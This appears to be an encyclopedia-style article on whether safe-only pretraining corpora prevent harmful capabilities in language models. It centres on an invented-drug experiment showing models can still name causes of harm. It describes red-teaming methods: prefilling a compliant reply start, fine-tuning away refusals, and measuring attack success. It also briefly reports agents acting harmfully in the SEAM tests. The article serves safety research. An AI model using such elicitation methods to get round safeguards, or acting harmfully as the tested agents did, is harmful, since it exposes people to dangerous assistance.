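# Unsafe generalisation from safe-only pretraining data

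## What is a safe-only training corpus meant to prevent?

Unsafe generalisation from safe-only pretraining data occurs when a language model becomes able to give harmful answers even though its training text contained no harmful passages. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text. Most of its knowledge comes from the documents its developer trains it on, so keeping dangerous documents out of training is an obvious way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A safe-only corpus is the extreme version of this approach, in which the developer removes or rewrites every passage that is unsafe under a stated rule. This method is based on the assumption that harmful abilities come from harmful text.

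### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, software splits a huge corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model guesses each token from the ones before it. After a batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another) so that the tokens that really came next become a little more probable. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity that training pushes down is

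$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The formula has no term for truth and none for harm. A first-aid leaflet and a poisoner's notebook count alike, and to predict either one well the model has to absorb something of its subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the product of this stage, the "base model", as a store of broad information that later stages refine.

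Pretraining corpora are too big for anyone to read, so developers have to use programs to find whatever they want to keep out. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and that the web portion alone started as 245 billion raw pages.

A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as in a list of exam problems. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on sample requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a person or another program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also teach refusal at this stage. During Beam's safety training, for example, a judge model rewarded answering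 harmless requests and declining or redirecting harmful ones. In Reflection's own tests, the finished model declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Why safety work moved into pretraining

People can remove a model's refusals with further training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make removing them difficult. Users have already produced thousands of versions of downloadable text models with the safeguards trained out. Fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless dataset can also weaken refusals accidentally. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, attribute this weakness to post-training, which may change how a model behaves while leaving its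 capabilities largely intact.

A model's capabilities matter more each year. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that work on biological sequences, sorts defences for downloadable models by when they act. A developer can limit access to an existing capability, try to remove it after pretraining, or prevent it from forming. Limiting access works poorly once the weights are public, because users can switch off any external filter and the developer cannot recall the copies. Removal is also difficult. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025 that existing "unlearning" methods can struggle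 to eliminate information on weapons of mass destruction without impairing other abilities.

A safe-only corpus is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights during pretraining, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. Experiments on real text, such as *Deep Ignorance* (2025), have given the idea some support.

### Filtering and rewriting

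Developers make a corpus safer in two ways, filtering and rewriting. Filtering removes documents or tokens that a rule or program flags as unsafe before training begins. Rewriting replaces an unsafe passage with a safer version, usually written by another language model, that keeps some of the original information.

The simplest filters block listed words or websites. More elaborate ones use a classifier, a small model trained to score text for some property. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, blocking words or websites is the easier way to remove specific facts or events, while classifiers can remove more abstract concepts but require more technical skill.

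Suppose the developer's rule forbids instructions for hurting people but permits descriptions of hazards. An invented web page about household products reads: "Quellane removes limescale from kettles. Mixed with bresk oil, quellane gives off a gas that makes people faint. To make someone faint without their noticing, mix the two in a closed room." Only the third sentence breaks the rule.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
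|---|---|
| None | All three sentences |
| Filtering whole documents | Nothing from the page |
| Filtering tokens | "Quellane removes limescale from kettles. Mixed with bresk oil, quellane gives off a gas that makes people faint." |
| Rewriting | The same two sentences, followed by "Exposing another person to this gas on purpose is dangerous and a crime." |

Filtering whole documents discards useful text along with the harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, reports that undesired tokens frequently appear in otherwise benign documents. Filtering only those tokens keeps more of the data, and rewriting the documents keeps the most. Li and colleagues argue that the information rewriting preserves helps a model separate safe behaviour from unsafe. Rathi and Radford also cite earlier work in which removing undesired content from pretraining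 made it harder to get correct refusals on the same subject afterwards, presumably because a model that has seen little about a danger is bad at recognising requests for it.

Under the last two treatments, the training data still shows which mixture makes people faint, and a human reader could quickly reconstruct the deleted sentence from that.

### What developers filter in 2026

Filtering training data is common practice, but public descriptions of it give little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens and lists safety filtering among the steps before training. To screen out illegal content, the company may use keyword rules, classifiers, and matching against digital fingerprints of known files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements at stages as early as the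 composition of the pretraining data. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI described safety classifiers that help "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content, a more modest aim than excluding it entirely.

Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods for Mythos 5.1 but does not state what the classifiers detect. Reflection gives more detail about Beam. It removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material, scrubbed sensitive personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. Saying only that Reflection filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data could easily suggest much broader filtering.

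Much of the field seems to filter at close to that level. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining relies on simple rules that catch a small amount of harmful text, such as pages from particular addresses or explicit profanity. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' published model descriptions often omit how much data the filter removed, which makes precise comparison hard. None of the companies above claims to have trained on a safe-only corpus. It remains an ideal, useful mainly for asking what perfect filtering could accomplish.

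### Safe sentences, safe corpora and safe models

The word "safe" can describe a sentence, a corpus or a model's behaviour, and arguments about filtering go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

Whether a sentence counts as safe depends on a rule that someone has to choose. The statement that quellane and bresk oil give off a dangerous gas is a useful warning for parents, but it could also help a poisoner. Casper and colleagues list this dependence on context as one reason that curating data at scale is hard. A stricter rule would remove the statement, so the corpus would also lose the warning.

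A corpus is safe-only when every passage in it passes the rule. Real filters miss some unsafe material, called residual contamination, so a corpus that its developer describes as safe may not be. Even a flawless filter checks passages one at a time, but during training they all adjust the same weights.

A model behaves safely when it gives safe answers to the requests people actually make, including attempts to get round its training. Checking this requires testing the finished model, since inspecting the corpus isn't enough. The tests need some care because a model can fail to give a harmful answer for quite different reasons.

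### Capability, propensity and refusal

Capability is what a model can do when it tries or is made to try. Propensity is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. A refusal is an explicit statement that the model will not do what the user asked. A model may be able to explain how to hurt someone (capability), never bring the subject up (low propensity), and decline when a user asks for it (refusal). Post-training mostly acts on propensity and refusal, whereas removing dangerous knowledge from the corpus is meant to reduce capability.

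Evaluators score these separately. On a set of 96 hard biology questions, Reflection found that Beam answered 37.9% correctly and refused 4.9%. Excluding refusals raises the score to 39.8%, which is closer to a measure of what the model knows, though the company cautions that models which refuse different questions are then scored on different sets of questions. Responses counted as refusals only if they explicitly expressed unwillingness, not if they were wrong or unfinished.

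Anthropic also separates a model's capabilities from its safeguards. During development, evaluators can use a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards to see what the model can do. Among released products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so one will block tasks that the other carries out for approved users.

A model that refuses a direct harmful request looks much the same as one that is unable to answer it. Developers use a safe-only corpus because they want the model to be unable to answer, rather than only trained to refuse.

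### Elicitation tests

An elicitation test checks whether a model that refuses a request can be brought to answer it. Direct requests are the easiest for a model to resist, and an evaluator learns little from them. Li and colleagues tried direct requests on three models with different kinds of safety training, and almost none succeeded against any of them.

Harder tests manipulate the input without changing the weights. The tester may reword or optimise the prompt, or may write the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Because the model predicts what comes next, it is more likely to continue complying than to switch to a refusal. The hardest tests to withstand change the weights. The tester trains the model further, on harmless or harmful examples, and then asks again.

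The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests in the test}}.$$

The numerator depends on which replies count as successes. Counting every reply that lacks a refusal is easy, but it includes rambling and useless replies. Li and colleagues therefore report a second figure for their real-text models, using another language model to judge whether each reply complied in an unsafe way.

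An attacker is also more likely to succeed with more tries. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all $n$ attacks. If each attack worked independently with probability $p$, at least one would work with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 1% chance per attack, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks works would be about 63%.

Dangerous answers reveal more about the original training corpus if they appear after further training on harmless examples, because a model trained on harmful examples may have learned the answers from them. Harmless examples cannot have supplied the dangerous facts, so a model that gives correct dangerous answers after training on them must already have had what it needed to produce those answers. A failed attack proves less, because a stronger one might have worked.

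Suppose a filter has removed every unsafe passage from a corpus. The training data still includes the fact that quellane and bresk oil give off a gas that makes people faint, along with countless recipes, repair guides and medical leaflets in which people start from an effect they want and look for something that produces it. Li and colleagues built a small invented medical world to test a situation of this kind, and got harmful answers from models trained only on safe text. For real corpora, Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved.

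## Why is knowing what causes harm different from knowing how to cause it?

A filter can delete the advice to mix quellane with bresk oil but keep the statement that the mixture makes people faint. The advice and the statement serve different purposes but rest on the same fact. How much a safe-only corpus can achieve depends on how hard it is for a model to derive the advice from the statement.

### One set of facts, two questions

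Suppose a textbook covers five invented drugs, A to E, and three outcomes: fever relief, sleep and heart failure. Its contents form a relation, which in mathematics is simply a set of pairs. With the cause first in each pair, the relation is

$$R = \{(A, \text{fever relief}),\ (B, \text{heart failure}),\ (C, \text{fever relief}),\ (C, \text{sleep}),\ (D, \text{sleep}),\ (E, \text{heart failure})\}.$$

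A forward question names a drug and asks for its effects. A reverse question names an effect and asks for drugs that produce it. In symbols, the answers are

$$R(a) = \{c : (a,c) \in R\} \quad \text{and} \quad R^{-1}(c) = \{a : (a,c) \in R\},$$

where $R^{-1}$, the inverse of $R$, is the same set with every pair turned round.

| Forward question | Answer | Reverse question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
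| What does A do? | Fever relief | What relieves fever? | A, C |
| What does B do? | Heart failure | What brings on sleep? | C, D |
| What does C do? | Fever relief, sleep | What causes heart failure? | B, E |
| What does D do? | Sleep | | |
| What does E do? | Heart failure | | |

A rule against telling people how to cause harm forbids only the last reverse question. But anyone who has the five forward answers can find B and E by picking out the drugs whose entries mention heart failure. Every pair in the forbidden answer is already in the permitted answers. So the rule restricts a use of the facts but leaves them in the corpus.

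Li and colleagues made the same distinction. In their invented medical world, only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes count as harmful. They allow forward statements about these outcomes because a user may well want to know about side effects, including whether two drugs are dangerous together.

Searching a list of five drugs for one that causes a given harm is trivial, but the search gets harder as the list grows. A printed telephone directory contains every number in a town, but someone who has a number and wants the name must read from the first page until they find it. A model's weights can't be read through like a list, and only experiments can show when a trained model can get from a harm to its cause.

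A developer who wants to be certain the forbidden answer is gone has to delete the pairs, even where they appear in warnings. Deleting only some of them is a poor compromise, because it removes information from doctors, who need to know the effects of every drug, and can still leave a poisoner the one drug he needs. If an outcome had 20 causes, and a filter had an independent 90% chance of removing each one completely, at least one would survive with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

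### Consequences of safe sentences

Reversing a pair is about the simplest inference. Other inferences combine separate facts. Suppose a rule forbids naming plants that could be used to poison people. An invented gardening page could still include "Ostrel seeds contain drug B", and an invented heart clinic leaflet could include "Drug B leads to heart failure". Both sentences pass because the first doesn't mention harm and the second doesn't mention a plant. Together they imply that ostrel seeds can cause heart failure.

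To put this generally, let $S$ be the sentences in a corpus, $U$ the sentences that the rule forbids, and $\mathrm{Cn}(S)$ everything that follows from the sentences in $S$ taken together. Perfect filtering guarantees that

$$S \cap U = \varnothing,$$

meaning that no sentence in the corpus is forbidden. For the corpus to imply nothing forbidden, a stronger condition has to hold:

$$\mathrm{Cn}(S) \cap U = \varnothing.$$

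The ostrel seeds example shows that the first condition does not guarantee the second. A filter that judges one passage at a time can check only the first. Even checking every pair is a huge task, because $n$ statements form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 500 billion for a million statements. A developer who found the dangerous pair would still have to choose between deleting the gardener's sentence and the clinic's, both of which are useful.

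It is easier to check whether a combination is harmful when someone has already put the parts together. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images and text together, calls a harm compositional when each part is benign but the pair is not. The researchers had a "teacher" model write a question to go with an image, then showed it the question alone and discarded the question if it was already harmful without the image. That procedure needs a known image and a known question, whereas in a pretraining corpus nobody knows which of the gardening pages would be harmful in combination with which of the medical leaflets.

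Scientists have overlooked useful consequences of their own literature for the same reason. In 1986 Don Swanson introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning unpublished conclusions that published work implies. His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. Some researchers had reported that fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. Others had reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on the first subject with 34 on the second and found no citations or other bibliographic clues to the connection. Read together, the articles suggested that fish oil might help. Swanson later noted that in April 1988 researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled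 trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve their tolerance of cold.

Fish oil is one of several such cases. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes seven examples, including one that joined magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect links. More than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence for that connection. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists several forms that such knowledge can take, including an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises and a hidden refutation of a hypothesis. Swanson and Smalheiser also point out that the number of possible combinations of related work can grow much faster than the literature. For a developer, this means that the number of things to check can grow faster than the corpus.

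Swanson and Smalheiser's examples also show that this kind of inference can fail. Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C, because the first effect may be too small or the two effects may occur only in different patients. They present a link between two literatures as worth investigating and say that joining them proves nothing. Their software matched words in article titles, and a subject expert had to judge which matches were meaningful. A model that combines safe facts into a harmful suggestion will therefore sometimes be wrong, and neither the model nor the person asking can always detect the error.

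### Facts and operations

Even when a forbidden answer follows from the corpus, the model still has to derive it. In the textbook example, this means starting from an effect and looking up its cause. A model can practise this lookup on harmless questions about fevers and kettles, and learn dangerous facts from other documents.

Li and colleagues' four categories make this easy to see.

| | Forward statement | Reverse statement |
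|---|---|---|
| **Safe outcome** | "Drug A leads to fever relief." Kept. | "Fever relief can be produced by drug A." Kept. Gives practice in looking up a cause. |
| **Unsafe outcome** | "Drug B leads to heart failure." Kept. Supplies the dangerous fact. | "Heart failure can be caused by drug B." Removed. |

Filtering empties the bottom-right cell. Training on the bottom-left cell makes the model more likely to continue "drug B leads to" with "heart failure", which is how it learns the fact. Training on the top-right cell makes it more likely to continue "fever relief can be produced by" with the name of a suitable drug. The top row contains many pairs in both directions, so it gives the model many examples of how to reverse a pair.

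A model could fit all those examples by memorising a separate answer for each safe outcome. It could also learn a general procedure for working from effects back to causes, and nothing in the training objective would limit that procedure to safe outcomes. Li and colleagues attacked models that had seen nothing from the bottom-right cell in pretraining and got correct harmful answers, though in fewer than half of the attempts.

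A developer could hardly remove the ability to reason from an effect to a cause instead of removing the facts. That would mean deleting every passage that reasons this way, including most advice on what to take for a headache or how to fix a leak. A classifier that scores text for dangerous subjects would not find these passages, since they can be about any subject.

The table omits what Li and colleagues call co-occurrence examples, which are sentences in their corpus that mention a drug and an outcome together without saying that either leads to the other. They label every example by whether its outcome is safe but do not specify whether filtering removed the unsafe co-occurrence examples. This could matter because a model may learn some of the reverse association directly from a sentence that mentions heart failure before drug B, even though the sentence states no cause.

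Drug design provides a real case of facts about harm being put to a new use. Drug designers use programs that propose molecules, and they penalise predicted toxicity so that the resulting drugs will be safe. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported what happened when they rewarded predicted toxicity instead. The program's proposals included known chemical-warfare agents, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. Urbina's group published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail. King's College London, a co-author's university, called it a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs in its announcement *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

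The program needed no new knowledge of poisons, because what it used to avoid toxic molecules was enough to search for them. But the researchers changed the goal themselves, so their result is not evidence that a model trained on safe text would learn the harmful use from other documents. Their experiment is closer to an attack on a finished model, in which a person supplies a harmful purpose for facts the model already learned in training.

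### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have long argued about whether an ability is more than a set of facts, and Ryle (1946) held in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that it is. A clever chess player could teach a stupid opponent every rule and maxim, and the opponent might memorise them all and still play badly, because he could recite a maxim without seeing that it fits the position on the board.

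Ryle argued that learning more facts does not by itself give someone the ability to use them. He took an example from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still does not see it, and the teacher can go on adding truths forever. For Ryle, the pupil lacks the ability to move from some facts to others, and knowing a rule of inference consists in having that ability. Ryle's later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, adds that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", and that inculcation is gradual.

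Working back from an effect to its cause is a procedure of this kind. A model can learn it gradually from thousands of harmless examples, even if no document states it. If Ryle is right, a model might know every dangerous fact in the corpus and still be unable to name a cause when asked, which would help the developer. But removing sentences about harm need not weaken the procedure, because the model can learn it from sentences about fevers and kettles.

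Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a person who knows how to do something knows that a particular method is a way to do it. They also rejected the endless regress. Drivers who brake at a red light use their knowledge that the light is red without first deliberately thinking about it, so applying a fact need not be a further skilled act.

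A learner at a swimming pool seems to be a counterexample to the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition about it. The instructor points at a swimmer and says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still cannot swim. Defenders answer that the learner knows the proposition only by observation, and that knowing how requires grasping it under a "practical mode of presentation". Several critics find this obscure, and one of them, John Koethe, worries that it reintroduces the ability under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparison with computer programs. On her proposal, a system represents a task practically by breaking it into the smallest operations it can already perform, along with ways of combining them.

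If Stanley and Williamson are right, knowing how to cause heart failure consists largely in knowing that giving someone drug B is a way to cause it. The permitted sentence "drug B leads to heart failure" conveys nearly all of that, so filtering would have removed one phrasing of the knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. The remaining practical question is whether the model can retrieve the fact when a request starts from the effect. On Pavese's version, that depends on whether the model has a lookup operation to apply, which again depends on the harmless reverse statements.

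A developer who accepts Ryle's view therefore has reason to focus on the everyday documents that give practice in finding causes, while one who accepts Stanley and Williamson's has more reason to focus on the descriptions of harm. Under either view, a model might still be able to fill in the bottom-right cell after the developer deletes it.

Language models, like people, can know a fact without applying it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, in situations where only the contents of the screen revealed the harm. The open-weight and flagship models acted harmfully in 70.9% to 91.6% of these tasks when they did not reason first, and in 17.5% to 51.9% when they did. They completed at least 91.8% of matching harmless tasks, so they could do the work and were not refusing everything. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction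 reduced the rate of harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

*SEAM* concludes that the agents have the safety knowledge but do not put it together from what is on the screen. Some of the improvement when a user mentions the hazard may have another cause, since the mention also signals that the hazard matters. The failure to combine facts led these agents into harm, but the same failure would protect people if it occurred in a model trained on a safe-only corpus. That protection might not last, because the agents did far better when they reasoned before acting, even though reasoning gave them no new facts about the hazard.

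### Was the corpus ever safe?

A critic can object that a corpus containing "drug B leads to heart failure" was never safe. If that sentence counts as unsafe, the model's dangerous answers are not puzzling, because it was trained on dangerous facts.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) provides some evidence for the critic's view. It trained models on text that presents content as something to avoid, and found that they learned to produce that content at rates comparable to direct exposure. An analysis of one model's internal activity suggested that this happened because its representations did not distinguish between warning against something and doing it. This is a concern for rewriting, which often turns an unsafe passage into a warning. It is weaker evidence against forward statements, because the warnings in the study displayed the content that the model later produced, whereas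 a forward statement about drug B only supplies a fact from which the forbidden answer follows.

The rule in the medical world can also be criticised for treating useful medical knowledge as harmful. Doctors who see a patient with heart failure have good reason to ask which drug might have caused it. The sample of harmful pretraining text that Li and colleagues print is written as a clinical case report that traces a patient's condition to two compounds. In a real corpus, that would be valuable medical writing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues more broadly that a model can judge whether a request is legitimate only from what the user types, which isn't enough in grey areas. It also notes that capabilities are hard to define and hard to trace to particular pieces of data.

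The critic is right that the verdict depends on the rule, but a better rule is hard to find. Li and colleagues tried a wider one that also removed forward statements about unsafe outcomes. Attacks then almost never worked, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Some of that drop was inevitable because the wider rule deletes facts about drugs' dangerous effects, which some permitted questions cover, but it is still a serious loss for a medical assistant.

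The wider rule was also easier to apply in an invented world than it would be elsewhere, because every unsafe outcome there carries a label and a program can find and delete all mentions of it. In real text, a rule strict enough to remove everything that could contribute to a harmful conclusion would have to remove the gardening page about ostrel seeds, and no one could apply it without first working out what the corpus implies.

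Changing the definition also doesn't settle whether a model trained on the six pairs will name a drug when someone asks for one. A printed textbook containing the same pairs never will, but a model might, depending on how it was trained and what attack is used.

### From naming a cause to carrying out a harm

Another objection is that a harmful answer may do little to help someone cause harm. In the medical world, an attack succeeds if the model names the right compound or pair of compounds. Someone who wanted to hurt a person would still have to obtain the drug, work out how much to use and find a way to give it. These steps take materials, skill and practice, and as Ryle illustrates with his chess player, instructions alone do not make anyone good at a task.

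The toxicity experiment has the same limitation, because nobody made or tested any of the proposed molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* observes that the experiment showed how easily the program could be redirected but left open whether the new structures were really toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", arguing that the world already has enough of them. The name of one more chemical weapon is of little use to a would-be attacker who is short of equipment and expertise.

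How much a name helps someone cause harm depends on what they already have. A hospital worker with a key to the drug cupboard has the materials and the training, and may lack only the name. Causing harm with quellane and bresk oil, which are both sold for home use, takes almost no skill. For a weapon that requires a laboratory, by contrast, the name may well be the easiest part to find.

A user can go on to ask about the later steps, and harmless documents may supply facts and operations for some of them too. But each step is another chance for the model to make a mistake. If a plan has $k$ parts and the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$, the whole plan is right with probability $q^k$. At $q = 0.9$, a one-part plan has a 90% chance of being right and a 20-part plan about 12%. The evidence on filtering so far fits this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report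 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes early signs that removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data works better against complex behaviour, such as help with developing weapons, than against simpler behaviour, such as writing offensive text.

The calculation is only a rough guide, since people can check a step and ask again, and better models make fewer mistakes. Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 implies that current models can supply far more than a name, though it doesn't show how much of a long plan a model trained only on safe text could work out. A correct name in an experiment is most worrying for harms that take only one or two steps.

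## What did a model learn from the safe part of an invented medical world?

Li and colleagues invented a medical world, MedSafetyWorld, with ten thousand drugs. They removed every statement that went from a harm to its cause, then tested whether a language model would still work back from a harm to the drugs that cause it. Anyone can do this with a list of five drugs, for example by picking out the two that cause heart failure.

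Real text makes such a test hard to interpret, because a harmful answer may have come from a page that the filter missed. In MedSafetyWorld, a program writes and labels every passage, so the experimenters can delete a whole category of text and be sure none of it remains. The model starts from random weights and trains only on this text, so it has no outside knowledge. Li and colleagues knew of no existing artificial dataset that combined reasoning with an explicit definition of safety. Casper and colleagues suggest using simple settings as one way to study how particular behaviours emerge.

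### Drugs, outcomes and links

The one-step version of the world contains 10,000 compounds, which stand for drugs, and 1,500 outcomes, which stand for symptoms and other effects. The program makes up their names from medical-sounding parts, such as "carvoraidon" and "bennexaafen" for compounds and "recurring light sensitivity" for outcomes. The links between compounds and outcomes are unrelated to real pharmacology.

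The program first marks some of the outcomes as unsafe at random, though Li and colleagues do not state what share. It then links each compound to one random outcome, links a compound to any outcome that still has no cause, and adds random links until there are 20,000. It also draws 6,000 links in which two compounds together produce an outcome. On average, each compound alone causes two outcomes, and each outcome has about 13 compounds that cause it alone and four pairs that cause it together.

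The program turns this graph into text by filling in templates. Each single link appears in 1,400 different phrasings, giving 28 million forward passages about single links alone. One reads, in part, "Agent: glynervoxil. Observed outcome: acute appetite loss." For safe outcomes, the program also writes reverse passages, roughly three for every ten forward ones. One traces "enhanced decision accuracy" to the compound normorainol. The program also writes passages that mention a compound and its outcome together in some other form, which are important for interpreting the results.

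The labels are random, so an outcome's name doesn't reliably show whether it is unsafe. Most of the unsafe outcomes that Li and colleagues print sound unpleasant, such as "intermittent chills", but one is "increased glucose regulation". The model can't rely on a general idea of harm and has to learn from examples which outcomes are unsafe. This may make its refusals easier to break than those of a model that has learned from a large corpus what harm is.

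### Why the dangerous facts stay in

Besides patients' interest in side effects, Li and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the forward statements about unsafe outcomes. A model that recommends drugs needs information about which ones are dangerous to check its own advice. And people can already find a drug's effects with a search engine, so a model that states them adds little risk.

The search engine argument is too broad. A search engine finds drugs that cause heart failure about as easily as it finds the effects of a particular drug, so by the same reasoning the reverse statements would also add little risk. The arguments from patients and from self-checking are better, because they are based on a use that would suffer without the forward statements.

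### The model, the corpora and the attacks

Li and colleagues trained a separate model on each version of the corpus. Each model has the same design as SmolLM2-135M, a small published model with 135 million weights, and was trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. Reflection used nearly ten thousand times as much text for Beam, but the invented world is small and the corpus repeats each fact many times.

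The baseline version of the corpus keeps everything. The filtered version omits the reverse statements about unsafe outcomes. The rewritten version uses a template to replace each of those statements with a safer one that describes the outcome as dangerous. A fourth version, with a wider filter, omits all text that mentions an unsafe outcome. The fifth takes the filtered version and inserts short verdicts throughout the text on whether the preceding passage is safe, which is the remedy Li and colleagues propose.

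Post-training then taught the models to answer questions. The program turned single links into forward questions and, about half the time, also into reverse questions. When a reverse question named an unsafe outcome, the target answer was a refusal, such as "I'm unable to provide guidance on causing dangerous physiological effects." This stage supplied no forbidden answers, but it gave the models practice in answering "what causes this?" about safe outcomes, in the same format as the forbidden questions.

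The attacks used questions about unsafe outcomes that post-training had not included. In one kind of attack, the tester began the model's reply with either the word "The" or a tag marking the reply as safe, and let the model continue. Li and colleagues report whichever opening worked better. In the other, the tester trained the model further on harmless examples and asked again.

An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained a correct answer. This standard is demanding, because an attack fails if the model complies but makes up a drug name. However, it does not distinguish refusals from wrong answers, and the published measures do not include the success rate of plain requests with no attack, which would show how firmly the models refused to begin with.

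### What the models answered

| Treatment of the corpus | Success when the tester begins the reply | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse statements about unsafe outcomes removed | 30.60% | 43.20% |
| The same statements rewritten as warnings | 43.00% | 62.00% |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | Close to zero | Close to zero |

With 500 test questions of each kind, 30.60% means 153 correct harmful answers from a model whose corpus contained no forbidden statement.

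Could the model have been guessing? An outcome has on average $20{,}000/1{,}500 \approx 13.3$ compounds that cause it alone, so a compound picked at random is right with probability

$$\frac{13.3}{10{,}000} \approx 0.13\%.$$

Random guessing would be expected to get fewer than one of the 500 questions right. A better strategy would be to always name the compound with the most outcomes. Given how the program draws the links, that compound probably has about eight, so this strategy would be right for about 8 of the 1,500 outcomes, or 0.5%. To reach 30.60% by guessing at random, a model would have to list about 270 compounds in each reply. The model had learned something about which drugs cause which harms, and could use it in the forbidden direction.

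The wider filter is a check on this. It removed every mention of the unsafe outcomes, and the model trained on the remaining text scored near zero when asked to name their causes. That is expected, but it rules out some other leak, such as a prompt that gave away the answer. The correct harmful answers must have come from the text about unsafe outcomes that the narrower filter left in place.

The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2 percentage points for 30.60% of 500. The choice of questions could easily move the result by 4 points either way, but that is far too little to make the filter look effective. Results can also vary between training runs, because two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights can behave differently. Li and colleagues report no spread across runs for MedSafetyWorld, although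 they do for their fine-tuning tests on real-text models.

A more serious problem is that it is hard to judge how much filtering helped. Li and colleagues plot the unfiltered baseline on a chart but do not state its scores in the text. They also report accuracy on permitted questions only as a single combined score, which leaves out how often the filtered model answers reverse questions about safe outcomes correctly. If it got 90% of those right, its 30.60% on harmful outcomes would mean that removing the forbidden statements had blocked most of the harmful ability. If it got only 35% right, the filter would have done almost nothing, because the model would be nearly as good at finding causes of harm as at finding causes of anything else.

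### Rewriting did worse than deletion

Training on the rewritten corpus led to more harmful answers than training on the filtered one under both attacks. The difference was 12.4 points when the tester wrote the start of the reply and 18.8 points after fine-tuning. Sampling error in the questions is too small to explain these differences.

The likely reason is that deletion removes the reverse passage altogether, whereas rewriting leaves a passage that still connects the harm to the drug. Suppose the original is "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" and the replacement is "Heart failure is a dangerous condition, and nobody should use drug B to bring it about." The replacement contains a warning, but it also trains the model to continue from "heart failure" to "drug B". The earlier finding that models learn to produce the content they see in warnings supports this explanation.

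MedSafetyWorld tests a crude form of rewriting that uses a fixed template. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method for real web text, in which a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, rewrites harmful passages to add context and explain their risks. This produced a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. Unlike a template, a model that rewrites each passage individually can leave out the one detail that makes it dangerous. But *Safety Pretraining* aims to preserve essential facts, and it requires each sentence to be safe "when read in isolation". A corpus can meet that requirement and still imply something forbidden once a model combines the sentences. Better rewriting may well improve on the 62.00% in MedSafetyWorld, but only if it gives up some of the information that makes rewriting attractive.

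### The price of removing every mention

The wider filter was the only change to the text that stopped the attacks, but it also reduced accuracy from 73.46% to 53.89%. Li and colleagues explain that removing all unsafe outcomes discards much useful knowledge and leaves the model with too little data to answer safe queries well.

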